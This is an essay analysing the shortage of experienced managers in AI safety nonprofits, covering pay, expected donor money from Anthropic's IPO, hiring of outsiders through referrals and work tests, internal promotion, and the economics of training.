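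The evidence from other occupations is less clear. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that the short-sighted model fitted data on career choice almost as well as the forward-looking one, although the two gave very different results in simulations. The National Academies also warn that Ryoo and Rosen's findings may not apply to people with doctorates, whose training takes much longer.

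Ryoo and Rosen concluded that if students already respond to future demand, governments shouldn't subsidise training ahead of it unless they know more about the future than students and employers do. This is probably a good rule for engineers, whose salaries and job prospects students can easily look up. It is weaker for AI safety, where a few donors decide much of the future demand. A grantmaker that plans to triple its AI safety budget in 2028 knows more about that demand than an operations director at a hospital does. The grantmaker could pay for training, but it could also just publish its plans and see who responds.

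Petroleum engineering is a good example of a labor market correcting itself. Average starting pay for graduates rose from $43,674 in 1997 to $86,220 in 2010, not adjusted for inflation, according to Miller-McCune's *Petroleum Engineering Shows U.S. Students' Hidden Prowess*. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) found that American universities responded by producing four times as many petroleum graduates in 2013 as in 2003. Nearly all of the extra graduates were American students.

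But pay had to rise a great deal, and the response took a decade. The boom also made it harder to find people to train the new engineers. KUNC's *Energy boom squeezes educator ranks in Colorado, Wyoming* (2014) reported that the Colorado School of Mines had gone from under 300 petroleum engineering undergraduates to about 900 in ten years, with the same number of teachers. A professor there earned a little over $100,000 and could have earned twice that in industry. AI safety has a similar problem if AI companies hire away the people who would otherwise run its fellowships and manage its junior staff.

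AI safety managers don't need a four-year degree, and many people already have the general skills. The delay comes mainly from learning about the field, and people disagree about whether that takes weeks or years. Higher pay could bring in experienced people quickly if it takes weeks, but if the job requires several years inside the field, today's salaries will mostly affect who is available around 2030.

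### How far pay can move

An oil company can pay more for engineers out of the revenue they help to produce. AI safety nonprofits depend heavily on donors, who often agree a budget before the nonprofit starts hiring. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If a nonprofit in the middle of a grant finds that it has offered too little for a COO, it must cut something else or ask its donor for more. Köllő and colleagues say that how quickly pay reacts depends on institutional arrangements and how many people have long-term contracts. Multi-year grants probably slow it much as long-term contracts do.

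Concerns about fair pay can slow the rise in salaries further. Suppose a nonprofit would have to raise its offer for a COO from $170,000 to $210,000 to get the person it wants. If it has four other directors who do comparable work, it may have to give each of them a $40,000 raise too. Hiring the COO would then add $370,000 a year to its costs, including $160,000 in raises for the other directors. The chief executive may reasonably prefer to leave the post empty for a few more months and hope that someone accepts $170,000.

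Many employers in the field also expect people to accept less than they could earn elsewhere. Advisers at 80,000 Hours use the term "impact sabbatical" for taking a lower salary for a few years and then returning to the private sector. Low pay may help employers find people who care about the mission, because other applicants have less reason to accept it. But it also discourages people with children and mortgages, and experienced managers are more likely than recent graduates to have both. Higher pay would attract more of these managers, but also more applicants who only want the money. Employers would reject many of those applicants, so the number of acceptable candidates would grow more slowly than the number of applications.

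The available salary figures suggest that nonprofits have trouble competing with AI companies on pay. The chief of staff job at 80,000 Hours paid at most $170,000 in the United States. Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* (2026) reports that in May 2024 Anthropic offered $140,000 to $190,000, plus shares, for an administrative job arranging executives' schedules, coordinating conferences and processing expenses. An administrator at an AI company could earn more than a chief of staff at a nonprofit, even without the shares. These are only two adverts, and living costs may explain part of the difference.

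The shares were worth far more than the salary. Anthropic's employees received options in 2024 to buy shares at an average of $1.30, and the company went public in November 2026 at $83. Somebody with 10,000 of those options would have gained about $817,000 before tax. Estimates of how many employees became rich vary. Mediafax cites one of about 2,800 current and former staff with at least $1 million in shares, while 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026) gives about 5,100, or 96% of the staff.

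Salaries for researchers make the problem worse within AI safety too. 80,000 Hours says the median technical job pays more than the median fieldbuilding job, though it gives neither figure, and that AI companies can pay some employees millions of dollars. It also says many fieldbuilding organisations pay about as much as similar private-sector jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions better pay as one reason students who organise university AI safety groups usually become researchers, even though their experience would suit them to fieldbuilding.

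If pay for operations leaders rose as much as it did for petroleum engineers, the top of the 80,000 Hours range for a chief of staff would go from $170,000 to about $335,000. Some donors could easily afford this for a few dozen people. Such salaries would be harder to defend to staff on ordinary pay and to the public, which tends to dislike charities that pay their managers very well.

Competition from AI companies may also ease. Someone who joins Anthropic now can't expect its shares to rise sixtyfold again, because the company is already worth about $1.5 trillion. And employees who have become rich no longer need a high salary. According to 24 Chasa, Andrew Benson, whose company tracks shares in private firms, told CNN that most people had stayed at Anthropic because they knew how much money they might give up by leaving. As employees sell their shares, that reason to stay will weaken.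 Some may take senior jobs at nonprofits, bringing a good knowledge of AI, though it is too early to say how many will.

### The money that is coming

In February 2026, Anthropic arranged for employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*). Its stock-market listing in November valued the company at more than four times as much and raised a record $81.3 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the resulting charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at a share price of $95. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64, which reduced their value to about $144 billion.

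Half of that money, about $74 billion, is in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns and to which it gave 5% of its own shares. Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will start giving money away. The rest is shares that employees have pledged and Anthropic's matching donations, which are worth up to three times what an employee gives. Anthropic's seven cofounders have also promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That promise isn't legally binding, and the $144 billion doesn't include it.

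Only part of this will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes charities for global health, poverty and animal welfare that also hope for a share. But even a small share would be a lot of money for such a small field. If donors spent 1% of the $144 billion on AI safety over five years, the field would receive $288 million a year. At $250,000 per person for salary and other costs, that would pay for about 1,150 people, roughly as many as worked full time in the whole field in 2025.

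More money could narrow or widen the gap, depending on what donors spend it on. Money for higher salaries increases a, the speed at which pay removes unfilled posts, while money for new projects increases g, the number of posts that growth adds. If new donations double a from 0.5 to 1 but triple g from 60 to 180, the number of unfilled posts rises from 120 to 180. Donors usually want to fund new work, so the gap could easily widen as the field gets richer.

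Employers' plans suggest that growth will be fast. The nonprofit that 80,000 Hours describes as going from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year would be in the bottom row of the table above. It may not be typical, but 80,000 Hours thinks many safety organisations will have to grow about as fast as the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their staff by five to ten times since 2023, which over three years is about 70% to 115% a year. According to Mediafax, Anthropic alone grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. That increase is roughly four times the number of people who worked in the whole of AI safety in 2025.

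Money has been scarce for some projects as well. Zvi (2025) helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety among other causes. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he writes that he struggled to find good applications in 2021, but that by 2025 many good applicants were outgrowing what the fund could support. New donations would let these organisations hire for some of the posts they want to fill, which could add to the talent gap.

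The new money could also disappear quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* warned that Anthropic's value might collapse or that employees might spend their money on themselves. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated 10%, but that they would have guessed higher. An 80% fall from $87.64 a share would reduce the $144 billion to about $29 billion.

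This risk makes hiring harder even if no crash happens. A hospital manager with a secure job would want to know that an AI safety nonprofit could still pay her in three years. If a crash came after many people had entered the field, AI safety could have a glut like the engineers', with experienced managers looking for jobs that donors no longer funded.

### Whether it can happen fast enough

Most of the money from Anthropic's employees can't reach nonprofits immediately. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the first one. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring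 2027. Some will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving with no deadline for paying out the money.

Somebody then has to decide who gets the money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and finds that they can't keep up with the field's needs. Suppose an employee donates shares in April 2027, a grantmaker takes three months to approve a grant, and the nonprofit takes eight months to find a COO, the length of one candidate's hiring process in the 2026 interviews. The COO starts in March 2028, and only then begins to build the systems that would let the nonprofit hire everyone else. This would be too late if, as Rodriguez fears, most people can no longer influence the outcome after 2027. The delay would be much less of a problem if the important decisions come in the 2030s.

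Donors and employers can prepare before the money arrives. According to Transformer, a donor named Kaufman argues that individual donations are worth more now if much larger ones are on the way. This argument is especially persuasive for donations that pay for managers, because a nonprofit needs managers before it can spend a large grant well. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization might grow a lot, partly so that it could spend faster. Pollard describes similar preparation at GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through mobile phones. It has spent this year arranging a larger supply of phones so that it can reach more people if donations increase. An AI safety nonprofit could prepare in the same way by hiring a COO a year before it expects to double in size, but it would need a donor willing to pay for someone who might at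 first look unnecessary.

Recruiting people who are already trained would ease the shortage faster than waiting for a new generation to train. The National Academies notes that after the United States expanded visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers could bring in engineers from abroad within about a year, which made the swings in engineers' pay shorter and smaller. AI safety could similarly draw on experienced managers from other fields if its employers were willing to hire them.

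## Whether a growing field hires experienced outsiders

### The people already applying

Experienced managers from other fields have begun applying for jobs in AI safety, which is the best evidence that the shortage could correct itself. The 18 professionals in the 2026 interviews averaged about 15 years' experience, and some had more than 30. They came from fields including government, law, healthcare, consulting, technology and education. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to look for work in AI safety, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences.

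Five interviewees thought public discussion of AI risk was reaching people far outside the AI safety community. Meanwhile, upheaval in government, nonprofits and big technology companies had left many experienced people looking for work they cared about. Two other interviewees, each with more than 25 years in government or international policy, knew groups of colleagues who were also considering a move into AI safety.

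Optimists predicted roughly this. So far, people have needed little more than information to apply, though it isn't pure self-correction, because organisations in the field had been advertising the shortage for at least a year. Some of these applicants won't be available for long because they have lost their jobs and need new ones.

Applicants reduce the shortage only if employers hire them. Thirteen of the interviewees called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had attempted, and seven could no longer justify the effort. The interviewees were self-selected, so these proportions mean little, but their accounts still show where a hiring process can lose a good candidate.

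### An outsider in a hiring round

Suppose a hospital manager with 15 years' experience wants to become chief of staff at an AI safety nonprofit. Her first difficulty is finding the job. Gergő (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, guessed that 30% to 50% of paid jobs in the field never go through an open hiring round. A commenter, Conor Barnes, put the figure at over 80% for senior jobs and about 20% for junior ones. Both estimates are impressions, but if Barnes is right, fewer than one in five of the senior jobs that might suit her go through an open hiring round.

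An experienced manager from outside the field may not recognise suitable jobs when she sees them advertised. Four interviewees said that AI safety employers use job titles that don't match those in other industries, and five described adverts that combined several unrelated jobs. Senior managers are also used to headhunters approaching them, and many would never think of competing with several hundred other applicants.

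A recruiter then reads her CV, perhaps for 30 seconds. Three employers said they found it hard to interpret experience from outside the field, and some people rely on stereotypes instead. Several people in AI safety told a public health specialist with over 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the work. She pointed out that public health staff constantly have to tackle new problems without enough information or money. People in AI safety have to do the same.

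Many employers next ask about AI safety itself. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended. Gergő describes a skilled professional whom Open Philanthropy turned down for a chief of staff job in the first round. The applicant had no idea why until they went to an effective altruism conference soon afterwards. Within days they could see at least some of what they had lacked, and they told Gergő, "Oh, I get it now."

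Employers vary in how much background in the field they ask for. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, wants applicants to have thought seriously about the risks. He also wants them to understand the idea of "takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but he doesn't mind whether they know the phrase. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest*, an advert for a chief of staff, describes involvement in the community as "a plus".

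If the hospital manager gets through, she does a work test, which is a sample of the job's tasks. The employers interviewed came closer to agreeing on work tests than on anything else. These tests should help outsiders because they show what people can do, regardless of whom they know. But they are far from perfect predictors of job performance. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), a review of research on hiring, put the correlation between work test results and later job performance at 0.54, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett and colleagues, 2022) lowered that estimate to 0.33 and put structured interviews at 0.42.

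A badly designed test does worse than this. One interviewee took a test that focused on different skills from those emphasised in the job description. Long tests also put people off. An applicant with 15 years' experience and a full-time job lost much of their enthusiasm for a post when they learned that it required a seven-hour test. The employer offered to pay for those hours, but the applicant cared more about the time.

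Interviewers can also misjudge an outsider. In eight accounts from the interviews, experienced candidates met interviewers who were still learning to assess operations or communications work. Some were early in their own careers, and some relied heavily on AI-written questions. One candidate reached the final interview after weeks of applications and tests and found that the interviewer didn't know their earlier answers.

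Some employers end their hiring process with a work trial, which can last several days and take place in person. The hospital manager would have to use up her holiday and might need a visa, while someone who already works in the same shared office could attend without these difficulties. Her references would also help her less. Her chief executive may praise her highly, but the employer can't know whether he praises everyone, and can interpret praise much better when it comes from someone they have worked with.

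One interviewee went through an eight-stage hiring process that lasted eight months and included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders, and a work trial. The interviewee said that applying for a more senior job in another industry would have demanded less. Over this many stages, a small disadvantage at each one compounds. If an insider has a 95% chance of passing each stage and an equally good outsider has an 85% chance, the insider gets through all eight 66% of the time and the outsider 27%. The real difference would be smaller, because someone who does well at one stage is likely to do well at the next.

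Most rejected applicants never learn what went wrong. The hospital manager can't tell whether she lacked a skill, failed to show it, or lost to someone slightly better, so she doesn't know how to improve her next application. Employers can fix some of this. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had many negative online reviews from applicants. A staff member concluded that GiveWell was moving too slowly and not telling applicants what to expect. After it improved its process, negative reviews fell to about 10% of the total over a year and a half, though that was only two or three reviews.

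### Showing judgement without a job

A researcher who wants to enter AI safety can publish a paper, and strangers can judge it. A hospital manager's good decisions are mostly invisible outside her hospital, and they weren't about AI safety. To get a job in the field, she has to show good judgement about AI safety, but she needs a job in the field to show it.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes trying to get round this. A freelance web designer, she spent six months on unpaid projects for two AI safety organisations, including a complete redesign of one group's website. She also took a course and attended a conference. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

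People repeatedly advised her to write publicly about AI safety, which she thought was a poor use of time for someone like an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed. He said candidates should demonstrate success in the job they want, but admitted that this is particularly hard in generalist jobs. In the 2026 interviews, a candidate with ten years in product development reported getting similar advice. They were told to prove their initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count. The candidate also suspected that employers who demand this much self-direction are selecting people who would rather not have an employer.

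Short paid contracts might break the circle. A nonprofit could pay the hospital manager to spend six weeks redesigning its recruitment process, and both sides would learn something even if no permanent job followed. One of Gergő's readers, who connects organisations with lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years' experience, recommends short projects because both sides can part without resentment if the fit is poor. Short contracts work best for self-contained tasks. A chief of staff has to learn how a particular leader thinks, and six weeks may be too short to show whether she can.

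### Why employers return to people they know

Employers can avoid much of this uncertainty by hiring through personal connections. Nearly all the employers in the first round of the 2026 interviews said or implied that they usually fill generalist jobs this way. Open hiring rounds often drew few applicants, or applicants who didn't know the field well enough. Gergő adds that a rigorous open round takes a lot of staff time, and that hiring managers in a small community think they already know most of the suitable people.

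AI has strengthened this habit. A good written application used to show that someone could think clearly and wanted the job enough to spend an evening applying. Anyone can now use AI to produce one in minutes, so it is much weaker evidence of either. Strong candidates whom nobody in the field knows lose the most, because writing was one of their few ways to stand out.

West described a related problem with wording job adverts. He wanted to ask for highly skilled people, but thought that putting "senior" in the title would discourage talented young applicants. He also thought that inviting anyone who "can do X" would mostly test applicants' confidence, and that asking for people who had already done X would exclude those who could easily learn it. Asking trusted contacts to suggest people worked well, but he acknowledged that it kept him from hiring outside his circle.

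*Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (Montgomery, 1991) shows how hiring through referrals can make sense for each employer and still harm people without connections. In its model, half of all workers are productive, but employers can't tell which until they have hired them. An employer hires an older worker, finds out how productive she is, and can then make an offer to a younger worker she knows. People tend to know others like themselves, so a productive worker's acquaintance is more likely than average to be productive. Employers with productive workers therefore recruit through them and offer more than the market wage, while other employers hire from the open market.

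As an invented example, suppose 50 of 100 younger workers are productive. Employers hire 40 of the 100 through referrals, and 32 of those are productive. That leaves 18 productive workers among the other 60, so an employer who hires from the open market gets a productive worker 30% of the time instead of 50%. Employers therefore offer less to everyone on the open market, including the 18 who are as good as the 32 but don't know anyone who could refer them.

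Experienced outsiders could reverse this. If another 100 people joined the 60 in the open pool, and half of the newcomers were productive, 42.5% of the pool would be productive. Employers who kept relying on referrals might take a long time to notice the change.

Evidence from other industries suggests that referrals are useful but that employers may overrate them. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) studied nine large firms in call centres, trucking and technology. Referred workers were about as productive as others on most measures, although referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents. The employers gained mainly because referred workers were less likely to quit and cheaper to recruit.

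Employers can also learn something from a referral that isn't on a CV. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, hired people through an online freelancing site and found that referred workers performed better and stayed longer than their CVs predicted. How useful a referral is depends on who makes it and why. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, paid people in Kolkata to recruit someone they knew. When the payment depended on the recruit's performance, people chose relatives less often and colleagues more often, but only the more able participants found able recruits.

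People in AI safety have good reason to recommend candidates carefully, because the field is small and a bad recommendation could hurt their reputation. But these experiments and company records don't cover senior managers at nonprofits. The similar productivity in the nine firms also suggests that an employer may lose little by hiring a capable stranger.

A simple calculation shows how growth affects a field that hires this way. Suppose employers fill 80% of senior posts through referrals and the rest through open rounds, where half of those hired are outsiders. Staff who came from inside the circle recommend an outsider 5% of the time, and staff who came from outside do so 50% of the time. If s is the share of senior staff who came from outside, then:

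outsiders' share of new hires = 0.8 × (0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s) + 0.2 × 0.5

If outsiders hold 10% of senior posts today, they make up about 18% of the next hires. Their share of posts then rises and levels off at 22%. Faster growth gets the share to 22% sooner but doesn't change the limit. If employers filled half their posts through open hiring rounds, the share would level off at about 35%.

These numbers are invented, but they help clarify the disagreement about networks. A network can widen further than pessimists think, because each outsider brings in others. But optimists can't rely on growth alone to keep widening it, because the limit depends on how employers hire. Growth would raise that limit if it forced employers to hire differently, as it might when a nonprofit doubling its staff runs out of people it knows.

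### How long it takes to learn the field

Several participants in the 2026 interviews thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs within weeks. Professional judgement, by contrast, takes years to develop. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to handle its relations with outside institutions. The new hire learned what they needed within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. The participant who had done the most hiring looked for experience at other nonprofits, where people have already dealt with compliance and funding cycles.

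People on this side also think employers screen too much for alignment, since the field's salaries already put off most applicants who don't care about the mission.

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* explains why many employers disagree. Leaders who think humanity could go extinct within ten years will set different priorities from those of an ordinary charity, and a senior manager sometimes has to make decisions for them. Staff who believe in the mission also tend to do better work. Teaching a newcomer about the field takes time, which small teams feel they don't have. 80,000 Hours quotes an expert who would accept several years' less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the leaders on strategic questions.

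Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, gave the example of a grantmaker from finance or venture capital. They could pick up the main concepts quickly, but it could take them much longer to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies for reducing AI risk, and who is already funding what.

A former organiser of an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn enough in weeks without far more individual mentoring than newcomers get. He said it was easy to read a short summary of the field's competing worldviews and wrongly believe you understood them, as he once had. He also worried that someone hired purely as an accountant might do that job well and then get an unsuitable strategic job at another organisation.

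Some of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different jobs. The successful outsider handled external relations, while the doubters are mostly thinking of strategy and grantmaking. But employers also disagreed about a single job, research manager. One said a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, and another said seniority mattered more because the background could be learned in weeks.

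A lack of time for training can keep an employer from hiring even a capable outsider. The outsider might need three months of regular help from a chief executive and then save her far more time than she spent. If the chief executive is too busy to give that help because she has no chief of staff, the shortage prolongs itself.

Employers who insist on context also think a bad hire does more harm than an empty post. Some candidates interviewed had heard employers say this openly, and found it odd in a field whose donors take large risks with grants. Gergő notes that funders may treat a dismissal as a sign of poor management. Someone who had worked in regulated financial services said that companies there accept occasional bad hires and worry more about leaving posts empty.

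Both policies can be right, depending on the cost of a mistake and how long the work will matter. Suppose a nonprofit can hire a chief of staff today who has a 60% chance of working out, or search for another eight months and find someone with an 80% chance. A good hire produces one unit of value a month. A bad one produces nothing and costs 12 units to put right. If the work matters for the next T months:

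value of hiring now = 0.6 × T − 0.4 × 12

value of searching longer = 0.8 × (T − 8) − 0.2 × 12

Hiring now and searching longer are equally good when T is 20 months. An employer planning for the next five years should keep looking, while one who thinks only the next year matters should hire now. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have more reason to accept less certain candidates. But if a bad hire costs 24 units, the longer search is better when T exceeds eight months, and an employer with a one-year horizon would do best to hire nobody.

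Nobody has measured how much harm a bad hire does in AI safety, or whether a longer search finds better people. An employer can reduce the harm by setting a probation period and limiting what a new manager can decide alone in the first few months.

### A manager's complaint and an employer's reply

Some experienced managers easily attract employers' interest but don't want the jobs. Around 2022, an anonymous manager with nine years' experience, who had run teams of more than 20 people, published a critique of how effective altruism organisations hire senior operations staff. Several organisations had approached the manager about jobs such as chief operating officer and chief of staff, but the manager chose not to apply for many of them.

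The manager objected to job descriptions that were mostly about setting up processes, or that presented the job as freeing the existing leaders to do strategic work. To someone qualified for a senior post, such a job could sound like doing whatever the leaders disliked. One employer more or less said that the manager would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions because they weren't technical. The manager thought that many leaders were young, had worked mostly within effective altruism, and undervalued people who would question their assumptions. In the final round for one job, the employer apparently saw a committed effective altruist as the "wildcard" because they had never worked for an organisation in the movement.

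A leader who had helped hire senior operations staff, and had spoken to about 60 applicants for a training programme, disagreed with much of this. They said that some candidates object unreasonably to any repetitive work, although leaders do plenty of it. The leader's main objection was that, in their experience, people who knew little about long-term risks often had strong opinions about an organisation's strategy, and these opinions made little sense to someone who knew more. If a new executive expected to shape strategy but the leaders kept overruling them, everyone would be unhappy.

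The leader's examples of strategic decisions were whether to hire junior or senior researchers, who the research was for, and whether to encourage people to work at weekends. The critic replied that most growing organisations have to choose between junior and senior staff, and that someone who has worked in many teams has a better idea of how weekend work affects people.

One reader sensibly combined these views, suggesting that the decision needs two kinds of knowledge but that one person doesn't have to have both. The leaders know what the organisation is trying to achieve and what it is willing to sacrifice. An experienced manager can predict the often gradual effects on a team of working every weekend for a year. This approach is less helpful for choosing the audience for research, which depends much more on how one thinks research reduces the risk. An employer could list the decisions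 a new chief operating officer would make in the first year and mark those that depend on beliefs about AI, which may be fewer than the employer expects.

Gergő expects hiring managers to choose a less experienced person who knows the field over an older professional they might have to argue with about which risks matter most. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, said he had often met prejudice against older people in effective altruism. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and worked for an organisation that advises people changing careers, disagreed. He said people had been receptive to his ideas when he was open to theirs.

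### Whether a hard way in selects better people

Some people suspect that the difficulty of entering AI safety is useful. Jobs in the field involve a lot of uncertainty and little supervision, and someone who has found their own way in has shown that they can cope with both.

Suppose 100 experienced managers want to enter the field and 40 of them would do well. If the difficulty of entering stops half of the good ones and three-quarters of the others, 20 good managers and 15 others get in. The proportion who are good rises from 40% to 57%, but the field misses out on 20 good managers, a large loss during a shortage. If the difficulty has nothing to do with ability and stops half of everyone, 20 good managers and 30 others get in. The field still misses out on 20 good managers, and the proportion who are good stays at 40%.

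The interviews suggest that money plays a large part in who manages to enter the field. Three interviewees said they could afford the move but knew others who couldn't. Karen Alston, who was also trying to enter the field, told Marais that one of her mentors was leaving it because of family obligations and the need to earn an income. Marais wondered whether some such selection was appropriate, since the field depends on a few donors and its jobs are insecure. But someone willing to take an insecure job with a salary may still be unable to work unpaid for six months.

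A difficult route into the field could favour weaker candidates. Managers with good alternatives lose the most by spending a year on applications, so they have the most reason to give up early. Former members of career-change programmes said the people who gave up included some with deep experience in technology, entrepreneurship and financial operations. Those who persist may be unusually committed or may not have had a better offer.

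Some people who stop applying stay in the field. Five of the interviewees had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy. One interviewee worried that this would produce many small, disconnected projects when promising existing ones needed help to grow.

The argument for making hiring difficult is reasonable when the obstacle resembles the job. An employer can probably learn something about how a person will perform from a demanding work test. It is much less likely to learn this from hidden vacancies and unexplained rejections, which it could remove without lowering its standards.

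### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Employers could check whether their questions about context screen out good candidates, without hiring anyone they doubt. An employer that rejects experienced applicants for knowing too little about AI safety could give the work test to ten of them, chosen at random. Someone who hadn't seen the names or CVs would mark all the tests. If the ten did about as well as the other candidates, the questions would be screening out good people. If they did well on management tasks but badly on strategic ones, the employer would have good reason to keep the questions for jobs that involve a lot of strategy. Ten people are too few to show much, so several employers would need to pool their results.

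To find out whether learning the field takes weeks or years, employers would have to follow people after hiring them. They could record each time a leader reversed a new manager's decision because the manager didn't know enough about AI safety. The people who say "weeks" would be right if outsiders had no more reversals than insiders after three months, and wrong if the difference lasted a year or more. The records would have to include outsiders who left early, or they would mostly cover the successes.

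Testing the optimists' prediction about networks requires only a record of where each senior hire last worked and how the employer found them. If outsiders' share of referral hires keeps rising, the field's networks are widening. If their share rises only in open hiring rounds, the field's growth is bringing in applicants, but employers' networks are staying much the same.

Employers could also check whether difficulty entering the field selects for better managers. They already know which of their managers spent a year getting in and which got a quick introduction from a friend. If the difficulty is useful, the first group should be doing noticeably better than equally experienced managers in the second.

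## Promotion, outsourcing and AI tools

80,000 Hours reports that many AI safety organisations have trained their own early-career staff for senior posts because they struggle to hire experienced managers who understand how the organisation thinks. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, told 80,000 Hours that great junior operations staff can often "eat their boss's job". For example, an operations associate might start by booking venues, then take over the events budget, and within two years run the whole programme.

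Promoting an associate to director of operations removes much of the guesswork from hiring, because the employer has already seen her work and she already knows the field. The employer then has to replace the associate, but that is easier than finding a director because plenty of juniors want the job. MATS's job advert *Research Manager* presents promotion as a normal career path there. Research managers have gone on to lead their own teams, and a senior research manager leads one to four others.

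Promotion works less well the faster an organisation grows. If nobody leaves, about 30% of staff have been there for at least three years at an organisation that grows by 50% a year, compared with 12.5% at one that doubles every year. If the nonprofit that plans to grow from 40 staff to 80 needs one manager for every eight people, it would have to promote five of its 35 non-managers within a year. Those five would be learning to manage while helping to recruit and train 40 newcomers.

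### Researchers who become managers

Many of the people available for promotion are researchers. Employers in the 2026 interviews said they recruited research managers from past research fellows, and moved researchers into management because they had no outside candidate. In young organisations, the founders often did both research and operations.

Promoting researchers makes sense because they understand the work and because employers may need fewer of them for research as AI does more of it. Researchers can also try management without committing to it, since some fellowships hire research managers on contracts of about three months. Someone who manages five research groups in that time sees how five mentors work, which would take over a year as a member of one group after another.

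Interviewees also described downsides. At one organisation, people without an operations background ran operations and made decisions as researchers would. Colleagues had to correct their work, and the organisation had to pay for more training. Elsewhere, researchers became managers out of duty, then used outside courses and AI tools to learn how to lead people. These are two accounts from a small set of interviews, and nobody has compared promoted researchers with managers hired from outside.

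Zurek argues in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that the field makes this problem worse by rewarding researchers more than leaders. In a company or a political party, people compete to lead because it brings more status and money. In AI safety, founders and leaders take on more risk and responsibility than technical researchers, often for no extra reward. Zurek also points out that when a researcher reluctantly takes over from a departing leader, outsiders can't see that the organisation failed to find anyone better.

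Training programmes also steer people towards research. Kairos and Constellation say, on anecdotal evidence, that research fellowships are better at turning people who are open-minded about their careers into researchers than at interesting researchers in other work. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than good researchers because fewer candidates wanted the job. Employers who promote from within are therefore often choosing from people who joined to do other work.

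An employer doesn't have to promote its best researcher to research manager. Zurek thinks a great researcher is unlikely to be a great leader too, but a research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. The best candidate may be someone whose own research is ordinary and who likes helping colleagues finish theirs. The field would lose little research by moving that person. It would lose much more by moving a senior researcher who supervises four juniors, because employers are already short of people who can supervise.

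### Why employers may train too little

An employer that trains its own managers spends money and time on them, and another employer may hire them as soon as they are good at the job. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) traces this worry to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1912 that firms would invest too little in skills because trained workers can leave.

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, gave the standard analysis. General training is training that is useful to many employers. For example, a hospital that trains a doctor makes her more useful to other hospitals too. If employers compete freely for staff, her pay rises by as much as her productivity, so the hospital that trained her gains nothing. It will train her only if she bears the cost herself, by accepting lower pay while she learns:

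pay during training = what she could produce without training − full cost of training

Suppose an operations associate could produce work worth $80,000 a year, and training her costs $30,000, including her own time and her teachers'. On Becker's account, she earns $50,000 during the training year. If her work is then worth $110,000 a year, every employer will pay her that much, so she gets the whole benefit of the training.

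In this model, employers' unwillingness to pay for training doesn't by itself lead to too little of it, because the trainee has good reason to pay. Training can still fall short when she can't afford it. An experienced manager with a mortgage may be unable to live on $50,000, and a bank is unlikely to lend her the difference. People who work unpaid for AI safety organisations to gain experience are paying for their own training in much the way Becker described.

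But many employers do pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke describe German apprenticeships, which follow a set curriculum and end in an outside exam, so the skills are useful to other firms. In a 1991 survey, an apprentice cost the employer about 29,600 marks a year and produced work worth about 11,700, for a net cost of almost 18,000. That cost included the time of trainers whom the firm would have employed anyway. If we leave out their time and assume that skilled workers produce twice what they earn, the average firm made a profit on its apprentices, but firms with at least 500 employees still lost about 7,600 marks per apprentice per year.

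American temporary-work agencies also taught people typing and computing for free, without requiring them to work for the agencies afterwards.

Acemoglu and Pischke explain this by dropping Becker's assumption of free competition. In *Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, an employer's profit on a worker with training τ is:

profit = f(τ) − w(τ) = Δ(τ)

Here f is what the worker produces, w is her pay, and Δ is the difference between them. The employer gains by training her only if Δ grows with training. In that case, the employer will pay for training until a little more would cost more than it adds to Δ.

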